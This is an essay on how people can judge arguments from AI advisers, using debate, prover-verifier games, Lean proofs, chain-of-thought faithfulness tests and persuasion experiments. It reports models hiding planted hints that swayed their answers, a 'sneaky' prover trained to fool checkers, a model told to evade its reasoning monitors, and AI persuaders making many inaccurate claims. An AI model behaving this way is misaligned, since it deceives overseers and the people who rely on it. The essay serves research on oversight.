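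They prove two results about a debate with d levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

without needing much more computing power than she has. The margin η gets smaller as Bob uses more. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right half the time is limited to about 1/512. If Alice has to settle on a strategy first and Bob responds to it, her best strategy is therefore to answer nearly every question correctly.

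Alice needs a stable argument and knowledge of the subclaims to win when she is right, but Bob can beat her when she is wrong even if neither assumption holds. Alice will lose the debate over a true claim if no stable argument for it exists. The hospital committee might then miss a better drug, but Alice could not use an unstable argument to get a worse one approved.

The rewards for honesty are small, though, so training would need around ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. This is 64 debates in the example, compared with 1,000 if an opponent had to guess at random among ten subclaims at each level. The size of Bob's calculation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. Going from two subclaims to ten raises this factor from 64 to about a billion. This is awkward because one way to make a conclusion stable is to support it with many separate pieces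 of evidence.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee covers only an average over many questions, so an Alice who is right 99 per cent of the time could still be wrong about drug B. The person who judges the last round also has to be reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors, and information that debaters might hide in the subclaims, as problems for future work.

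Their own paper illustrates how hard it is to find errors in a proof. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the six researchers later found and fixed the mistake. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, for rejecting proofs based on one researcher's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

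### Experiments with human and machine judges

Most experiments test whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, without training the debaters to reach an equilibrium. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time when a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

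Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

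If the committee's verdicts were as accurate as the human judges' verdicts, whichever drug was better, a verdict for B after a debate would have a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3, and would raise the committee's credence that B is better from 0.3 to 0.76. An unaided verdict for B would have a ratio of 1.5 and raise it only to 0.39.

But the judges in these experiments lacked facts that a debater could supply by quoting the story, whereas the committee may also be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than a single consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when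 everyone had the same information. The evidence for debate is therefore stronger when the judge lacks facts than when the judge can't follow the reasoning.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described the results of such experiments only as "some positive signs". How to train language models with their protocol remains an open question, but they recommend keeping its division of labour, in which the prover chooses what to examine further and the estimator only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be.

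### Solutions written for a weaker checker

An arguer can also make checking easier by writing a clearer argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do this on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

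During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Although the researchers had trained the helpful prover only to convince a small model, people with little time to check its solutions also became better at judging them. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training a model only to get correct answers, however, could make its solutions harder to follow.

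The sneaky prover is like the arguer who tests ten versions of an argument on a stand-in for the listener. Training against it makes the verifier stronger, but the prover also learns to write wrong solutions that people accept. Someone who reads a clear solution therefore still needs to know whether the prover that wrote it was trained to be sneaky. The experiment used short school problems, so it doesn't show whether such training would help with an argument too long for anyone to read.

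Brown-Cohen and colleagues place this work within wider research that applies single-prover interactive proofs to machine learning. Some of that research, such as Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), is meant to establish that a model's output is correct, and some is meant to make models easier to interpret.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a reader can have a computer check each step of an argument. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author or understand the proof. This goes further than Easwaran's transferable proofs, which an expert has to be able to follow.

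A kernel that never accepts an unsound proof also protects against an arguer who tries many versions of one. The arguer might still search for a bug in the kernel, which is a good reason to keep it small enough for experts to examine closely.

But a person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. A reader has to read the definitions as well as the theorem, and check that the author hasn't added an unproved assumption. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but for advanced mathematics it may still take an expert.

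Mathematicians recently had to deal with many results, only some of which had formal proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing work by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

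OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4 per cent of the total, but readers had hardly begun to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

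Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

The failures affect how many of the published proofs are likely to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 336 of 4,000 problems, and that for one in a hundred of the others it wrote a wrong proof that nobody at OpenAI caught. About 37 of the 373 published results, or one in ten, would then be wrong, even though such errors were rare among the problems it failed to solve. A reader would have to allow for this with an unformalised proof, but not with one that the kernel had accepted and whose statement she had checked.

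Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs in an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. An advisory group of mathematicians, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), describes a similar norm for human authors, who should understand their argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. The group points out that people can now get arguments from AI that they cannot understand or verify themselves.

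Even a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and published both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they didn't match. Lemma 8.6 in the paper is stronger than what the Lean code proves. The team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

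Hansen doubts that the problem is fatal. He thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the final statement in Lean is the right one, but readers who want to learn from the paper or use one of its lemmas in other work need every lemma to match the Lean code.

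In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several mathematicians also said they believed the proof in the 166-page paper was correct but had gained little understanding from it. A formal check can show that a conclusion follows without explaining why.

Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, everyone else has to take the company's word for it, because a kernel, an opponent or a reader has nothing to check.

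Formal proof could help the hospital committee with only part of the adviser's case. The adviser could prove in Lean that a formula gives the probability that B is better, given the data and some assumptions. Lean's kernel could check that proof, but not whether the patients existed or whether the assumptions suited them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave less exact ones to the prover and estimator. The committee could then ask A's adviser to challenge the data and assumptions, but it would still need someone it trusted to look at the hospital records the advisers disagreed about.

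## What an AI's stated reasons are evidence of

The hospital committee can ask its adviser, an AI system, why it recommended drug B. The committee can treat the stated reasons as an argument that B is better, and check them as it would anyone else's. It can also treat them as the adviser's testimony about why it recommended B. As testimony, they help only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the recommendation.

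An unfaithful explanation can be a good argument. Suppose an adviser would have recommended A, but recommends B because the committee's chair said he was hoping to switch to B. The adviser doesn't mention this, and writes instead that all four registered trials found that B cures more patients and has fewer side effects. If the committee looks up the trials and confirms this, it has good reason to prefer B, whatever produced the recommendation.

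A faithful explanation can also be a bad argument. Suppose the adviser writes that it recommended B because B is the newer drug, and this was its only reason. The committee learns almost nothing about which drug is better, but it learns to give the recommendation little weight.

A committee needs the adviser's report of its reasons only if it can't check the whole argument and has to rely partly on the adviser's judgment. In that case, it matters whether the trials or the chair's remark shaped that judgment. Even a faithful report wouldn't guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between two measures of unfaithfulness and whether a model's answer was correct, but by one of those measures, models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers.

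### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a language model's answer, so they can't compare its stated reasons with the real ones. Instead, they add a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its stated reasons mention the hint. These reasons are often a "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

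As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the examples in a prompt so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern. These cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning itself to see whether a model's answer depended on it (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these figures to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent and chose 4.67 per cent, the nearest wrong option.

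The researchers also cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of science questions, the full reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent for algebra problems. The model could apparently answer most of the science questions without its written reasoning, so that reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached those answers. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they needed it less.

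*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of openness. In a further test, training by reward made models use hints more often, but they still mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

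Young repeated the main test with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and again with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged this in about 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and was 79 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key, 54 per cent for a professor's opinion and 36 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

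DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 75 per cent in this test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his standard for counting a mention was looser. Judging the same 10,276 cases by another method raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. He also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the model.

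Readers who see only the final answer usually learn less. In a rough keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in 88 per cent of their chains of thought but only 29 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Models may be less able to conceal an influence that takes some work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models tested sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, but most rarely did this with complex hints.

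Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves something out. They replaced explanations that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so those answers had depended on the reasoning even though it was incomplete. They also asked for many explanations of the same answer. One small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

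Their objection shows that silence about a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. But this doesn't help the committee much, because if the adviser leaves out the chair's remark, the committee can't tell from the explanation that the remark mattered, even if the explanation is merely incomplete, not unfaithful.

Later models may also disclose less than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show how often the model omits an influence in ordinary use.

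### What silence is worth

Suppose the committee has a credence of 0.5 that the chair's remark changed the adviser's recommendation. The adviser would mention such an influence 25 per cent of the time, and would never mention one that made no difference. Its explanation doesn't mention the remark. The probability of this silence is 0.75 if the remark mattered and 1 if it didn't, so the committee's credence should fall to

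0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.43

The silence is weak evidence because an adviser that had been influenced would usually have been silent too.

Models also sometimes credit an influence that made no difference. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave eleven leading models questions with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer when it was suggested but at most once in the four reruns. The suggestion counted as non-influential if the model did not give that answer when it was suggested, or gave it in at least three of the reruns.

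The table uses their rates in place of the 25 per cent and again starts from a credence of 0.5.

| Model | Credits a suggestion that changed its answer | Credits one that made no difference | Credence in influence after silence | Credence after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
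| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 68% | 10% | 0.26 | 0.87 |

A mention of a suggestion in Claude Opus 5.5's stated reasons is good evidence that the suggestion affected its answer, but the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that it didn't. GPT-5 mini's stated reasons mention suggestions most often, but they do so almost as often when the suggestion made no difference, so they are weak evidence either way.

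The last row shows that training can help. Zhou and colleagues reran questions to find out which suggestions had influenced a small model's answers, then trained the model to report them in its final line. Before the training, it had credited only 6 per cent of influential suggestions. Another copy, trained to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought, still did no better than chance in its final line. The researchers trained only fairly small models, and they warn that a reader might take "relied on: none" as proof that no suggestion affected the answer.

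In practice, the committee shouldn't start at 0.5. Suppose the adviser would recommend B in 30 of 100 similar cases without any remark, and the chair's remark changes 7 of the other 70 recommendations to B. The adviser then recommends B 37 times, and the remark is responsible for 7 of these, or 19 per cent. At Claude Opus 5.5's rates, an explanation that doesn't mention the remark lowers this only to 18 per cent. The committee can be fairly confident that the remark didn't matter, but that is because such remarks rarely matter, and the adviser's explanation adds almost nothing.

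The true effect of silence might be even smaller. The adviser's recommendation agreed with the chair, so the committee needs to know how often models credit a suggestion they agreed with when it made no difference. The published rates for suggestions that made no difference also include cases in which the model disagreed. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at answers that agreed with the suggestion, the eleven models were still poor at distinguishing suggestions that made a difference from those that didn't.

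### Reasons written after the answer

The adviser might also settle on B first and then compose reasons for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They recorded the internal activity of five small language models just before the models began to reason about yes-or-no questions, and used it to predict the final answers. When they compared a case that would end in "yes" with one that would end in "no", their accuracy in telling the two apart was usually above 90 per cent. It was lower on logic puzzles, at 69 to 88 per cent, probably because the models needed the written reasoning to solve them.

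The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer. The models often switched, and wrote reasons for their new answers. One model justified a wrong answer about sport by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other explanations, the premises were true but the conclusions didn't follow from them.

These results may not apply to every model. The same method rarely changed the answers of a model trained to reason at length. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step of reasoning. Whether a model's answer is settled before it reasons seems to depend on both the model and the question.

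Reasons written to support a settled answer resemble filtered evidence, because the writer can leave out whatever doesn't support the answer. Suppose the adviser settles on a drug before it writes anything and picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. Its recommendation of B has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the committee's credence that B is better from 0.3 to 0.63. If the adviser can write reasons for either drug that the committee can't fault, reading its reasons for B should leave that credence at 0.63.

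Now suppose the adviser is just as accurate but writes out the reasoning that produces its answer, and this reasoning is sound whenever the answer is right and flawed whenever it is wrong. The committee finds 60 per cent of flaws and wrongly faults 5 per cent of sound reasoning. If the committee finds no flaw, its credence rises further, to 0.80.

But an argument can be sound even if it was found after its conclusion. A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and only then find a proof, and the proof is no worse for that. Lanham and colleagues add that reasons written afterwards can still be faithful, as they would be if the adviser had chosen B for its cure rate and later said so. How much the argument should count depends on whether the adviser could have made an equally convincing case for A. Cox's models often couldn't defend a wrong answer without a false premise or a bad inference,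 which a careful reader could have caught. The committee could ask another system to argue for A. If the two cases are equally good, the adviser's reasons shouldn't sway the committee.

### Testimony, trust and reliance

Some philosophers would object to calling the adviser's report testimony. In a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Billy Wheeler asks whether knowledge from robots is like knowledge from a watch or like knowledge from a person. When a watch shows the wrong time, its owner may stop relying on it but doesn't hold it responsible. Testimony, on the account Wheeler discusses, depends on social trust. The hearer can blame the speaker for a falsehood and, on some views, needs no further evidence of reliability before believing the speaker. Wheeler suggests that some robots can testify because people can trust them in this way.

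Others think that only people can be trusted. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites Freiman's view that speaking of trust in an artefact is a category mistake, and notes that the word "reliance" avoids the problem. A shopkeeper may rely on thieves to stay away because they fear her cameras, but she doesn't trust them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes several accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance. For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on someone's good will. Russell Hardin thinks that trusting someone requires believing that their interests include one's own. Nickel and Vaesen distinguish predicting that someone will do something from judging that they ought to. If trust requires a motive such as good will, AI systems don't seem suitable objects of it.

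People can also rely on a system with little or no trust in it, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), which treats reliance as behaviour, namely what someone does after handing over a task. A committee that follows the adviser only because the adviser has passed many tests relies on it in this sense.

The dispute affects what the committee may assume before it has any evidence. If the adviser can testify as a colleague can, an anti-reductionist might let the committee believe it unless there is some reason for doubt. If the adviser is an instrument, the committee first needs evidence that it works. When the adviser reports its own reasons, requiring evidence first seems safer on either view, because the experiments with hints already provide a reason for doubt.

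*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people apply different standards to different things an AI system says. They treat its statements about history or law much like other testimony, checking them where they can and adjusting their trust to the subject, but they dismiss its reports about inner states outright, without asking how accurate such reports have been. An explanation of why the adviser recommended B is easier to assess than a claim to find something interesting, because the committee can delete the chair's remark and ask again. It can then build up a record of how accurate the adviser's explanations are.

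Philosophers also disagree about whether reliability is enough without reasons people can understand. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, the committee may follow an accurate adviser whose reasoning it can't understand, much as it may believe a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works.

An adviser's accuracy is an average, so it can mislead in a particular case. Suppose the adviser chose the better drug in 900 of 1,000 past comparisons. It was right in 860 of the 900 comparisons whose trials included patients like the committee's, but in only 40 of the 100 whose trials included only younger patients. If the trials of drug B also included only younger patients, the overall 90 per cent figure is badly misleading. The committee would learn of the problem from a faithful explanation that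 mentioned the patients' ages. An unfaithful explanation might reassure the committee and leave it worse off than if it had been given no explanation.

The committee could also discover this problem by sorting the test results by age, but only if it thought to do so. A good test record can therefore justify relying on the adviser in cases like those the committee has tested, even if nobody understands how the adviser works. Understandable reasons are most useful for deciding whether a new case is like the tested ones.

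### What would justify relying on the adviser

The committee could start by asking questions whose answers it knows but the adviser doesn't, such as comparisons from unpublished trials. A perfect score on 100 of these would be good evidence of accuracy, but a system that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would still get all 100 right about one time in twenty. The committee could also test the adviser's explanations, by planting remarks like the chair's and counting how often the adviser mentions the ones that changed its answer. Neither test rules out an adviser that behaves well on routine questions and misleads the committee when more is at stake.

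Next, the committee could reword its question by swapping the order of the drugs, replacing their names with letters, or asking whether A is better than B instead of whether B is better than A. If the adviser says in one answer that A is better and in another that B is, at least one answer is wrong, however good the reasons look. But an adviser that always favours B would pass, so consistency is only a minimum requirement.

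Rewording can also reveal what caused an error. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program containing a function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given the inputs 10 and 2. The language model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

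The committee could also test what the adviser's reasons predict. If the adviser says it recommended B because B has fewer side effects, it should be less inclined to recommend B when A has fewer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions for 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question with one or two details changed, once with the explanation and once without it.

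The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, the score would be 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained information about how they decided. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

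But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

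The committee can change the question and see what the adviser does, rather than having to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for language models by having an AI investigator edit a prompt, collect new responses and measure how often the behaviour changed. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help another AI predict which edits would change the behaviour, so for now such tools don't seem able to replace the experiment.

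To test the adviser's explanation for recommending drug B, the committee could ask for a recommendation thirty times under each of three conditions: with the original information, with the two drugs' side effects swapped, and without the chair's remark. If swapping the side effects makes no difference but removing the remark usually changes the recommendation to A, the explanation was unfaithful, and the committee would have to judge the case for B entirely on the trials. If swapping the side effects usually changes the recommendation but removing the remark makes no difference, the committee has better grounds for relying on the explanation, though it has tested only the influences it thought of.

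## How people respond to arguments from AI systems

Most people read an AI system's answer and its reasons, then decide how much to believe, without repeating the question dozens of times to find out what produced the answer. Researchers have observed tens of thousands of people doing this. Most could judge whether the reasoning made sense but had to take most of the facts on trust.

### Explanations for wrong answers

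In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people in the US rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw a short explanation by the language model GPT-3. Some verdicts were wrong, and the researchers call the explanations for these "deceptive", though GPT-3 had only completed the sentence "This is true because" for a false headline, or "This is false because" for a true one.

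The researchers' estimates imply these average final ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the change in people's ratings. The explanation raised ratings of false headlines and lowered ratings of true ones by about a quarter of a point each. This was enough to make people rate the false headlines as more believable than the true ones. When another 610 people rated trivia statements, explanations for wrong verdicts had no clear effect beyond that of the verdicts.

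Explanations for wrong verdicts also changed headline ratings more (by 0.68 points) than explanations for correct verdicts (0.39 points). Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that someone who already rates a true headline as probably true has much more room to move away from the truth than towards it.

Danry and colleagues also tested whether people notice bad reasoning. Suppose a headline blames vaccine production for most of the climate crisis, and the AI system calls it true because vaccine factories use freeze-drying. The factories do use freeze-drying, but the verdict doesn't follow from that. When the verdict on a false headline didn't follow from the reason given, the average rating was about 2.35, compared with 2.58 when it did. People therefore seem to catch some bad reasoning even when they can't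 check the facts. But the difference was small, and it didn't appear for true headlines or for trivia.

People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less likely to be misled by wrong verdicts on headlines, whether or not the verdicts came with explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation for it. The experiment used only 28 headlines, a very old model, and explanations the researchers had selected for quality. It measured beliefs only immediately after people read the feedback.

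### More claims, less accuracy

Readers who don't know a subject can still notice a gap in an argument, but they have trouble telling a false statistic from a true one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model produces a lot of statistics. In their experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with language models that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

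Each model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Giving facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted them by 8.3 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values shifted them less than that, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

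The conversations with the most claims also tended to be the least accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it concentrated on facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies.

Once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims may appear because a model that has to make 25 claims in one conversation runs out of well-established ones.

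The hospital committee should therefore be wary of a long list of facts from its adviser. If 62 per cent of 25 claims are accurate, nine or ten are inaccurate, and the committee won't know which. It would learn more by checking a few claims at random than by reading the rest of the list.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants in the UK discussed a policy by text with either a person or a model, without being told which. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated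 topic.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, learned which of their conversations had worked, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

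The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. If each claim added 0.3 points of persuasion, as in the 2025 experiments, making 25 fewer would have reduced the models' effect by 7.5 points. It fell by 4.2, so later claims may add less than early ones. But the restrictions also changed the models' speed and message length, so the smaller number of claims may not be the only cause of the drop.

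Participants were very bad at telling when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This was true whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. But AI models can exploit this weakness with far more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with roughly five for the coached debaters.

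In a separate experiment, 2,888 people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. An AI model increased donations by 21 pence on average, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But a short-lived effect might still be enough for an adviser to change the decision on drug B if the committee votes the same afternoon.

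The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI, which may have slowed the human persuaders. A colleague the committee has known for years might do better against an AI model than a champion debater did.

### The same method for true and false beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect remained two months later. People who talked to the model about something unrelated hardly changed their minds. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb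 and colleagues extended this work to theories that were still developing.

When AI models change people's minds, what they write seems to matter more than any belief that a computer is neutral or unusually well informed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

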